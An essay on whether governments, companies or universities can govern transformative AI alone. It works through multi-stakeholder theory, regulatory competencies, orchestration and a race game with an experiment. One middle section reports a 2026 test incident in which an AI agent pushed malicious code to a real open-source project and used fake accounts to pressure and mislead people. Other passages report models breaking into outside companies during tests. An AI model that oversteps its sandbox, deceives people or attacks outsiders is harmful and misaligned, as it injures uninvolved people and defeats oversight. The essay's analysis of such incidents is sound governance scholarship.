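# Can governments, companies or universities govern transformative AI alone? The case for multi-stakeholder governance

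## What a single-sector solution would have to do

In multi-stakeholder governance, governments, companies, researchers and civil society each have a defined role in making, checking or enforcing rules. Its advocates recommend it for artificial intelligence (AI) because they think the technology is too complex and global for any one sector to govern alone. They reject single-sector solutions, in which one sector sets the rules, checks compliance and enforces them, and at most consults the others. Examples would include a state agency that licensed AI models and punished offenders on its own authority, an industry association whose members policed one another, or a council of scientists with the power to halt a project.

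The argument is mostly about transformative AI, a term that comes from the funder Open Philanthropy. Its *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines the term as future AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on effects, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, so the term is broader than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence".

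The term "transformative AI" is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, since it is unclear what would make a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". A legislator therefore cannot write a legal duty that takes effect when AI becomes transformative. Most of the rules under discussion instead target frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

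### Governance and the three sectors

*Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015), a study of the idea in international relations, adopts a definition of governance as the coordinated management of issues toward chosen outcomes, whether or not a government does the managing. Governance covers only matters of public concern, so it includes an agreement among firms on which AI models are too dangerous to release, but not a firm's decision about its own office hours.

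The usual three sectors are government, business and academia. Government can pass laws, collect taxes and compel compliance. Business builds and sells the technology. Academia, meaning universities and research institutes, produces knowledge and tests other people's claims. Civil society is separate from these three and includes charities, campaign groups, trade unions and other associations that people form outside the state and the market. The effects of the technology fall on the public, which acts mostly through the other groups, as voters, customers or members.

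Other writers divide stakeholders differently. Raymond and DeNardis count states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society, but not universities as a separate group. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, groups researchers with specialist evaluators and standards bodies in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), and gives the public and civil society their own group. The choice matters a little, because asking only whether government, business or academia should govern AI excludes the people affected as candidates.

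### Four arrangements that people confuse

In multilateral governance, states make decisions by agreement among themselves, and no one else decides. The UN General Assembly governed this way when it set the terms of an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes both. Scientists may fill such a panel and companies may speak at such a dialogue, but states hold the votes.

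Raymond and DeNardis count governance as multi-stakeholder only if it involves at least two classes of actor, concerns an issue those actors regard as public, and has procedural rules that spread authority among them. Their example is ICANN, the organisation that administers the internet's domain names. Several kinds of actor take part in running it. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) distinguishes an "executive" format of this kind from an "ancillary" one, in which an intergovernmental body brings companies and civil society into its own process. If these outsiders only give advice, the ancillary format is still multilateral governance, with more participants.

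In polycentric governance, many independent centres make decisions, their tasks overlap, and no single centre is in charge. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where many local authorities make decisions side by side. A system is polycentric if it has many such centres, whatever their type. Raymond and DeNardis point out that a diplomatic arrangement between states or an industry association of firms is therefore polycentric without being multi-stakeholder.

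Under co-regulation, the law sets duties, companies or private bodies write the detailed rules, and a public authority can enforce them. The European Union's AI Act works roughly like this for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote a code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and a company that signs it can show compliance with the Act by following it. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them for new models a year later. The Act is an imperfect example of co-regulation because independent experts, rather than companies, wrote the code.

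### Externalities, public goods and free riders

Four ideas from economics recur in arguments about who should govern AI. One is the externality, an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it. The standard example is pollution, because people living near a factory breathe its smoke even if they have no part in its sales.

A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as national defence or a stable climate. The definition doesn't depend on whether a government or a firm provides it. Free riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives an example. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, that person loses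 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whether or not Sally pays. The same is true of Sally, so nobody builds the station, and both end up worse off than if they had split the cost.

That is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all did their part, but conflicting interests get in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes it from a coordination problem, in which people want the same thing but lack information. For example, two friends might agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different ones. A shared calendar can solve a coordination problem, but it wouldn't help Bob and Sally, because their interests conflict.

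AI safety has some of the same structure. A developer that spends three extra months on testing bears the whole delay, but its rivals share the benefit of any reduction in the risk of a disaster. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) classes AI governance, like climate change, as this kind of trap, and gives five conditions for one: several actors decide independently, each one's choice harms others, each gains by defecting whatever the rest do, all of them regret the joint outcome, and there are serious barriers to enforcement. Removing any one condition ends the trap. Deposit insurance did this for bank runs, because savers whose deposits were safe no longer gained by withdrawing first.

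A single sector can sometimes solve a collective action problem. The state did so for bank runs with deposit insurance, and it ordinarily uses taxation to fund undersupplied public goods. Solving such a problem first requires someone who can change the payoffs, so the case for sharing the work across sectors has to explain why no single sector can do that for AI.

### What makes a technology complex and global

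The explanation usually rests on four features of the technology, one of which is that much of the know-how is private. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an October 2023 essay in Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman noted that academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index. People who want to know what these systems can do depend heavily on the firms that make them.

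A single-sector solution would also have to cope with the speed of change. Chesterman recalled a dilemma that David Collingridge described half a century ago. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. Faster change shortens the time between these two stages. It also keeps changing what counts as frontier AI, which is why the World Internet Conference's 2026 report defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold of computing power.

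AI's effects also cross borders. A model trained in one country can run in another and do damage in a third, whose regulator may have no authority over the developer. Finally, AI has many uses. Chesterman contrasted it with nuclear energy, which involves well-defined processes and specific, unevenly distributed materials. The same language model may draft a contract, tutor a child and look for flaws in a bank's software, and no single ministry or profession understands all three settings.

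These features come in degrees, and other technologies share them. Medicines are complex and cross borders, yet national agencies license them. So calling AI "complex and global" settles little unless we identify which task of governance its complexity or global reach obstructs.

### The tasks of governing

Suppose a new model might help an amateur break into the computers that run a power grid. Somebody has to find out whether it can (*knowing the risks*). Somebody has to decide what the developer must do before releasing it (*setting rules*), check whether the developer did it (*checking compliance*), and stop or punish a developer that did not (*enforcing*). Somebody has to explain these decisions to the people who depend on the grid, hear their complaints, and face consequences for getting them wrong (*answering to those affected*).

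The middle three tasks come from the general theory of control. Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance* divides any control system into a standard, a way to monitor behaviour, and a way to correct it. A thermostat needs only these three, but a regulator must also discover what is dangerous and justify its standards to the people they affect, which adds the first and last tasks. The five tasks require different abilities, which the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal group as expertise, operational capacity, independence and representativeness.

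Scott also observes that different organisations often perform the three functions. In most wealthy democracies, legislatures make the rules, departments, agencies and private bodies monitor compliance, and courts apply formal sanctions. The United States is unusual in often giving all three jobs to one agency. Since legislatures, agencies and courts all belong to the state, a single sector can divide the tasks among separate bodies. A defender of state-led governance can therefore accept every warning about concentrated power without inviting a company or a university to take part.

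Current arrangements for AI cover the five tasks unevenly. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in safety evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss work that agencies do not disclose. The pattern is still plausible, because it is easier to set up an office than to give it the means to inspect a frontier model.

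### Three claims that often travel together

"No sector can do it alone" may mean any of three things.

- *Insufficiency:* no one sector is enough by itself.
- *Necessity:* each sector is indispensable, so that an arrangement without it must fail.
- *Joint body:* the sectors govern better through one shared institution than through separate bodies that check one another.

Even if no sector can govern transformative AI alone, it does not follow that every sector is needed. Government and companies might each fail alone but succeed together. A government that employed its own scientists and could compel companies to open their models to inspection might not need universities. Even if every sector were indispensable, each might do its part best by working separately rather than through a joint body. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes such an arrangement: developers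 are responsible for safety testing, the organisations that deploy AI for local monitoring, regulators for standards and liability, and civil society for criticism and democratic pressure. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that several centres of authority with overlapping jurisdictions are preferable because redundancy makes the whole more resilient. A single joint body gives up some of that redundancy in exchange for agreement.

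Published arguments move easily between the claims. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, starts by stating that AI governance cannot belong to states alone, which is a claim that states are insufficient. Within two paragraphs, it reports that inclusive governance is "necessary", because without broad participation the public may reject the rules or narrow interests may capture them. This second claim needs its own evidence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls multi-stakeholder governance "necessary but sometimes not enough", and gives the example of a digital identity platform whose nominally multi-stakeholder community may lack the power to protect people from downstream harm.

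One convincing case of a sector governing a comparable technology well by itself would refute the claim that no single sector is sufficient. Successful governance without one of the sectors, such as universities, would refute the claim that all of them are necessary. The claim about a joint body needs a comparison of designs, which a list of single-sector failures does not provide.

### Leverage, interest and the argument as a whole

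In a 2023 essay, Chesterman concluded that the tragedy of AI governance is that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and those with the most interest have the least leverage. Companies had the leverage but also strong incentives to keep building. Most states had legal tools but feared that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. International institutions might have eased that fear, but they were struggling with collective action problems and gave companies little role.

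This describes the situation in 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Its duties on general-purpose models have since become enforceable. Even in 2023, Chesterman named the EU and China as exceptions, large or single-minded enough to impose tough controls. Chesterman also saw two ways out, to "broaden the table or shrink the companies". The first is multi-stakeholder governance, but a state does the second alone, through competition law or by breaking the companies up, so someone who fully accepts the diagnosis could still favour state action alone.

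The case for shared governance therefore needs more steps than the slogan suggests. Set out in order, it runs:

1. Governing transformative AI means performing all five tasks, wherever a dangerous system might be built or used.
2. No single sector now has all the abilities that the tasks require.
3. No sector can acquire the missing abilities by itself in time, or without losing ones it already has.
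4. Each sector, left to judge its own performance, has interests that pull against doing the tasks well.
5. Safety from AI is partly a public good that crosses borders, so members of a sector can free ride on one another, and no sector contains an authority able to stop them everywhere.
6. Arrangements that divide the tasks among sectors can combine their abilities and check their interests, at a cost in speed and clarity that is worth paying.

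These premises are supposed to show that no single-sector solution is sufficient and that multi-stakeholder governance would do better. The first three form an argument from ability. The fourth and fifth form an argument from incentives, which would hold even if one sector had all the expertise. Only the sixth gives a reason to share governance. The other five are compatible with the view that nobody can govern transformative AI, separately or together.

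A defender of state-led governance will attack the third premise first. Governments lack expertise today, but they can hire it, fund it, or order companies to share what they know, while neither a company nor a university can order a government to do anything. A defender of company-led governance is more likely to attack the fourth premise, arguing that lawsuits, insurers and nervous customers already give developers enough reason to be careful.

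## The abilities that governing requires, and who has them

Governments could answer the charge that they don't understand AI by hiring engineers, but a regulator needs more than understanding. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) lists four requirements. The article concerns how multinational companies treat workers, human rights and the environment. Treaties had done too little to control that conduct, so companies and campaign groups had begun to write voluntary standards. Abbott and Snidal asked what these standards could achieve and where they fell short.

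### Four competencies

They call the requirements competencies.

- *Expertise* may be technical, economic, social or normative. Finding out whether a model could help an amateur attack a power grid takes technical expertise. Deciding how much of that risk people should have to bear takes normative expertise.
- *Operational capacity* is the ability to get things done, and includes money and management.
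- *Independence* means independence from the targets of regulation.
- *Representativeness* is the degree to which a regulator reflects the interests of everyone with a stake.

Abbott and Snidal do not list legal authority as a separate competency. They consider it only when they assess states, probably because the schemes they studied were voluntary. The omission matters for AI because a developer determined to release a dangerous model can ignore a voluntary standard.

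Firms know their own business better than anyone else and manage well, but they represent narrow economic interests and can't oversee themselves independently. Their self-regulatory schemes also tend to be opaque. Abbott and Snidal point out that this opacity hurts sincere firms too, because outsiders can't tell them from the rest.

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as human rights groups, have normative expertise, can rouse public opinion and are largely independent of the companies. But they have little money or business knowledge, and critics often ask whom they represent. An NGO may choose policies that please its donors, and a worker rights group will usually care less about economic growth than the typical voter does.

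The article assesses states as regulators of business across borders, so they do worse than one might expect. In that role, they know little about how companies operate, have weaker authority and tend to promote national interests. A footnote adds that developed states have most of the competencies they need at home. Intergovernmental organisations, such as UN agencies, do better on many competencies but have little authority, money or management capacity.

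That footnote matters for the argument about AI because, if a rich state can regulate well within its borders, its weakness is its limited reach beyond them, and the claim that "no sector can do it alone" depends on there being no world government. A government may also lack expertise in AI at home, because so much of the know-how is private, but expertise is only one of the four competencies.

### The governance triangle

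To compare the schemes, Abbott and Snidal drew a triangle with states at the top corner and firms and NGOs at the other two. Intergovernmental organisations count as states. Each scheme is a point, and the larger a group's share in running the scheme, the closer the point lies to that group's corner. The triangle has seven zones:

- Zone 1, states: the European Union's environmental management scheme, EMAS.
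- Zone 2, firms: the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which American forestry companies set up.
- Zone 3, NGOs: the human rights standards for business that Amnesty International's British branch proposed.
- Zone 4, states and firms: the UN Global Compact, which asks companies to commit to broad principles of conduct.
- Zone 5, states and NGOs: the Principles for Responsible Investment, through which UN bodies work with investors. Abbott and Snidal class socially responsible investors with civil society.
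- Zone 6, firms and NGOs: the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber.
- Zone 7, all three: the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which covers payments by oil and mining companies to governments.

The case for sharing the work comes from combining the triangle with the competencies. A scheme near a corner has only the abilities of the group that runs it. Nearer the middle, businesses bring the means to put standards into practice, NGOs make the scheme more representative, and the mixture makes it harder for any one group to control. Schemes in Zone 7 should therefore be best equipped to regulate. Abbott and Snidal support this mostly with reasoning and examples, and they don't measure whether schemes with more competencies protected workers or forests better.

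Universities have no corner of their own in Abbott and Snidal's scheme. Abbott and Snidal use "NGO" for nearly every private body that isn't a target of regulation, which would put universities in the same category as Amnesty International. Their article mentions universities mainly as sellers of branded clothing, which anti-sweatshop campaigners have pressed about where the clothing comes from. Universities play a different part in governing AI, where they mostly supply research and testing. The last row of the table below therefore extends Abbott and Snidal's scheme and is not their own judgment.

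| Group | Expertise | Operational capacity | Independence | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Unrivalled on their own business | Strong management | Lacking | Narrow economic interests |
| NGOs | Strong on norms, weak on business | Can mobilise opinion; little money or management capacity | Substantial | Varies, and often in dispute |
| States, across borders | Limited knowledge of business practice | Reduced authority and capacity | Weaker where national interests are at stake | Own citizens first |
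| Intergovernmental organisations | Often better than a single state's | Little authority or money | Often better than a single state's | Broader, but powerful states often dominate |
| Universities (extension) | Strong on methods and testing, weaker on unreleased models | No power to inspect or punish | Substantial, unless developers supply the funding or access | Weak, since academics answer mainly to their peers |

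No row is strong in every column, which supports the premise that no sector now has all the abilities that governing AI requires. But a row for developed states acting at home would come close.

### An incident in July 2026

A recent case shows how the abilities were spread in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer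 to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Few people had access to the model in the form that misbehaved. Anthropic had built it. To measure the most it could do, AISI was running it with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. The business news site CTech reported that AISI gets such access under voluntary agreements with developers.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and staff ended every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody had built a monitor for the exercise. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, also noticed the behaviour while looking for projects to help with after more than 20 rejections for internships. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story, describes how Demir found the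 malicious code and posted a warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, insisted that Demir was wrong. Demir began to doubt the accusation, but stood by it after checking it with Anthropic's own Claude chatbot.

Anthropic had more access than anyone else but did not foresee this. In an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic conceded that its auditing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its first search of its own records also missed one of the four, though the evidence had been there since January. Staff found it only because they were assembling files for an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

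Several parties could each stop part of the problem. AISI could shut down its own test, the maintainer could reject the code, and GitHub, the site that hosted the project, could suspend the fake accounts. Only Anthropic could retrain the model. AISI, a research body, had no power to order retraining, though another public authority might have. It's also unclear who would have paid for the damage if the attack had succeeded. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

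Demir and the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a British government test, and neither had anyone who might have installed the software. Demir thought the opponent was a human hacker until AISI got in touch. AISI afterwards notified the GitHub users the agent had dealt with and planned an independent review by METR, but it announced no role in that review for the people the agent had targeted.

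These events offer some support for state-led governance, since AISI, a public body, found the problem through its own procedures, stopped it in an hour and published an account a week later. AISI also acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It had the expertise and operational capacity, but it wasn't independent of the test under investigation and had no claim to represent a student in Texas.

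The case gives less support to the idea of a joint institution, because AISI, Anthropic, GitHub and a volunteer each did something useful without belonging to any common body. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident, and Anthropic's called it "a serious failure of alignment". That is some evidence that separate organisations can examine the same event without a shared board. Relying on this arrangement would still be rash, because AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases and one of the safeguards was a student who wanted experience for a CV.

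### Hiring what is missing

Money can buy expertise and much of operational capacity, and AISI is evidence that a state can build technical expertise of its own. Independence and representativeness are harder to buy because they depend on a regulator's relationship to other people. If a company hires its fiercest critic, the critic is no longer fully independent, because the company pays their salary. A government can hire a company's best engineer and still have courts and elections behind it, although it may worry about the engineer's loyalties.

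So governments can fill more of their gaps than companies can. But they can't buy a claim to speak for people in other countries, or authority over a developer abroad. The lack of expertise listed in the table is therefore a weaker objection to state-led governance than it first appears, and these cross-border limits are a stronger one.

Buying help also involves a trade-off between competence and control. *The governor's dilemma* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2018) starts from the claim that no governor has enough capabilities to govern single-handedly. A "governor" is anyone who tries to govern, such as a ministry or an international body, and every governor has to work through helpers. The dilemma is that competent helpers are hard to control, and controlling them tightly makes them less competent.

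Economists usually treat this as a problem of information, in which the helper knows more than the governor and can exploit the difference. In *Competence versus control* (2020), Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argue that power is the more fundamental problem. Suppose a ministry hires a laboratory to test AI models. If the laboratory is the only one able to do the tests well, the ministry depends on it, and the laboratory can bargain over its terms even if the ministry knows exactly what the laboratory is doing. The ministry could regain control by limiting the laboratory to a list of permitted tests and approving each change, but then the laboratory would be less likely to find a danger that the listed tests don't cover.

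AISI's relationship with developers is similar. It needs access to their most capable models, which it gets by agreement. A developer that withdrew would leave AISI with much less to test, and this gives the developer leverage even if it never withdraws. A law compelling access would reduce that leverage, but AISI would still depend on company staff to explain how an unfamiliar model works.

A state can rely on outside help without sharing its authority. An air force buys its aircraft from private manufacturers without giving them a say in where they fly, and a government could likewise hire testers while keeping every decision about AI for itself. But the dilemma suggests that these decisions may be less free than they look when only two or three organisations can do the testing.

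Multi-stakeholder governance has this problem too, since it relies on more helpers, any of which may become hard to replace. Its advantage, if it has one, is that a governor with several competent evaluators depends less on any one of them. A government could get the same advantage by hiring several contractors.

### Rivals instead of partners

Sectors could also keep their abilities separate and watch one another. Abbott and Snidal see merit in this. When many schemes regulate the same industry, a company that captures one has not captured the rest, and rival schemes have an incentive to expose the capture. Members can also apply pressure by leaving. Some unions and NGOs left the Fair Labor Association, a scheme that brought clothing companies and campaigners together, because they thought it too weak, and they set up a stricter body. Some conservative firms also left to start their own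 scheme.

The same episode also shows the drawbacks of competing schemes. A company that faces several schemes can choose the most lenient, which tempts the others to relax their standards. In forestry, industry schemes tightened some rules to compete with the Forest Stewardship Council, while the council loosened some of its own. Abbott and Snidal consider the outcome of such competition extremely hard to predict. Small producers struggle to afford compliance with several schemes at once, and shoppers can't tell the labels apart. Coverage is also uneven. Clothing brands attracted many schemes because they had reputations to protect, but hardware makers went largely unregulated because few consumers had heard of them.

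For AI, the choice among schemes is worrying. If developers could pick their own assessor from a competitive market, cautious assessors would lose clients to more obliging ones unless customers, insurers or the law treated their assessments differently. The gaps also matter, because public pressure falls most easily on companies with famous chatbots and might miss a less familiar developer that sells only to other businesses.

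Bringing all three groups into one body would avoid some of this, but Abbott and Snidal found few schemes with all three in charge. Some of those were temporary, like the Apparel Industry Partnership, which the US Department of Labor convened, or relatively weak, like the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative. Schemes run by a single group were far more common, especially those run by firms. Groups that are used to fighting each other bargain slowly and suspect each other's motives. This is a problem for defending multi-stakeholder governance on grounds of ability, because the arrangement that should have the best mix of abilities is also one of the hardest to set up and keep going.

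### Orchestration

Abbott and Snidal want states and intergovernmental organisations to act as orchestrators, which convene, support and steer the private bodies that do much of the regulating, rather than leave the sectors to sort this out themselves. They blame many of the weaknesses of international schemes on an "orchestration deficit", a shortage of such steering that arises because no world state exists to supply it.

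Orchestration may be *directive* or *facilitative*. A state directs when it attaches binding conditions to something companies want, as the EU does for firms that take part in EMAS. It facilitates when it brings the parties together, pays some of the costs or endorses a scheme that meets a public standard. The US Department of Labor did this for the clothing industry, and the State Department has funded several labour rights schemes. An orchestrator can also help weaker groups take part, spread lessons from one scheme to others, and press competing schemes toward common standards so that companies have less to gain by shopping around.

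The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models resembles the directive kind, because outside experts wrote the details while public authorities kept the power to enforce the law behind it.

How much control an orchestrator has depends on the kind of helper. *Two logics of indirect governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes orchestration from delegation. In delegation, a principal works through an agent whose authority it has granted and can take back. In orchestration, the orchestrator works through an independent intermediary, which it has to persuade or support. (The 2009 article uses "orchestration" more loosely, to include binding conditions.) A government can dismiss a contractor, but if it disagrees with an independent university laboratory, it can only withdraw its help.

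Orchestration also gives states a special role in governance that is supposed to be shared. Other groups supply much of the knowledge and do much of the work, but the state decides which schemes to support and can step in when they fail, at least within its own borders. A defender of state-led governance could accept most of this arrangement.

States willing to do the job are hard to find. Abbott and Snidal warn that rich countries have little reason to bear costs to improve conditions abroad, and that powerful firms will resist. Poorer countries may suspect that foreign standards are disguised protectionism. AI changes the incentives somewhat, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it, whereas poor conditions in a distant factory mostly harm the people who work there. But the countries with the most influence over frontier developers also profit from them, and a government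 that hopes to win an AI race may not want to slow its own developers.

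## Can AI companies govern themselves?

If governments are reluctant to slow AI developers, the developers could slow themselves. They already have the expertise, control their models directly and can act within days. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some tests after models got out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. A regulator would first have had to find out about these problems and establish that it had the power to intervene.

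*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei still wants legislation, but a law that takes years to pass may regulate models that nobody uses any more.

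Carelessness can also cost a company money. Customers, staff and investors may leave a developer with a reputation for dangerous products, and a court may make it pay for the damage they cause. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued five AI developers over the risk of losing control of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Liability needs courts, so it isn't pure self-regulation, but it lets each company decide how to be careful, as defenders of company-led governance want.

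Companies sometimes do more than the law requires, and their voluntary rules can act as a trial run for laws. No law required Anthropic to publish its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, or to add filters in May 2025 that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that California, New York and the European Union (EU) later began to require such documents. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but Williams and Freund agree in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation.

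Some of these steps were expensive. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a list that Amodei gave in reply to a critic, which includes delaying the release of the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei conceded that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each step, but Mowshowitz accepts that the steps came at substantial cost.

### Harm to outsiders, and judging one's own case

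Reputation and liability restrain a company only if people learn what it did. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that during a test it ran, one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI startup, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier. KTVU reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three outside companies during a cybersecurity test Google ran in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

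A company that evaluates its own models also has a reason to judge them leniently. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a finding that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund point out that this gave the company an incentive not to make the finding. Such an incentive can influence the finding even if nobody lies, because test results are often ambiguous and people who want to release a product may read them as permitting it.

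Companies also try to influence the rules others write for them. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings about AI helped the companies set the terms of their own safety protocols just as they were preparing to sell shares (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which can be true even if the experts are right.

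Even a company that hid nothing and judged itself strictly would have rivals. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. That is one insider's opinion, although WSVN reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed.

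### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are developing similar models, and each must decide whether to be careful or fast. The table shows invented payoffs for one company, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Company is fast | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two AI companies each choose between being careful and going fast. If its rival is careful, a company gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Each company does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 2, although both would have got 3 by being careful. When thousands of researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in AI training in 2023, the philosopher Tim Juvshik warned in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider'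 problem* that companies that paused voluntarily would let others get ahead.

A penalty for going fast can change the result. A penalty of 1.5, for example, reduces the payoff from going fast to 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one. The payoffs from being careful are still 3 and 1, so both companies now choose to be careful. Without a penalty, going fast gives a company exactly 1 more in either case, so any penalty above 1 is enough to change their choice, while a smaller one leaves both companies racing.

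The penalty has to apply to both companies, though. Suppose it applies to only one, perhaps because the rival is in another country. The company that faces the penalty stays careful and gets 1, while the rival still gains by going fast and gets 4. The penalty has made one company behave better but put the less careful one ahead. It has also given the careful company a good reason to lobby against the penalty, because it would get 2 if both were racing.

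Self-regulation looks more promising if the companies race more than once. Each can then promise to be careful until the other goes fast, and to go fast in every round after that. Suppose there is always a 50% chance of another round, so the race lasts two rounds on average. A company that stays careful expects 3 per round, or 6 in total. A company that goes fast gets 4 immediately and expects a total of 2 from later rounds, which is also 6. If the chance of another round is above 50%, a company expects more from being careful, and no outside penalty is needed. But this requires that each company can see what the other did, and that no single round settles the race. If the first company to build transformative AI gained a permanent lead, its rival would have no later round in which to retaliate.

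The payoffs also cover only the two companies. If both earned 3.5 by going fast, they would have no reason to agree to slow down, even if they trusted each other completely. But outsiders would be in as much danger as before.

### An experiment with the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race online. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one rival, and in every round each chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a one in five chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2,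 or the two split them if they tied.

A winner could still lose everything to a setback, however. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. By the rules in the instructions, two players who always chose Safe could each expect about 59 units from a race of nine rounds, the average length. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 units at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. At the two higher risk levels, both players would therefore have done far better by always choosing Safe.

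The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. They had preregistered their main predictions, recording them before collecting the data. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. Both groups chose it about 56 per cent of the time, and the difference between them was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). The researchers also expected a participant's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

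The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations from the 60 per cent group and 0.32 from the 90 per cent group. These effects are small to moderate, and they may partly reflect who took part. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

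The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were further behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again. The researchers had not preregistered either test, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

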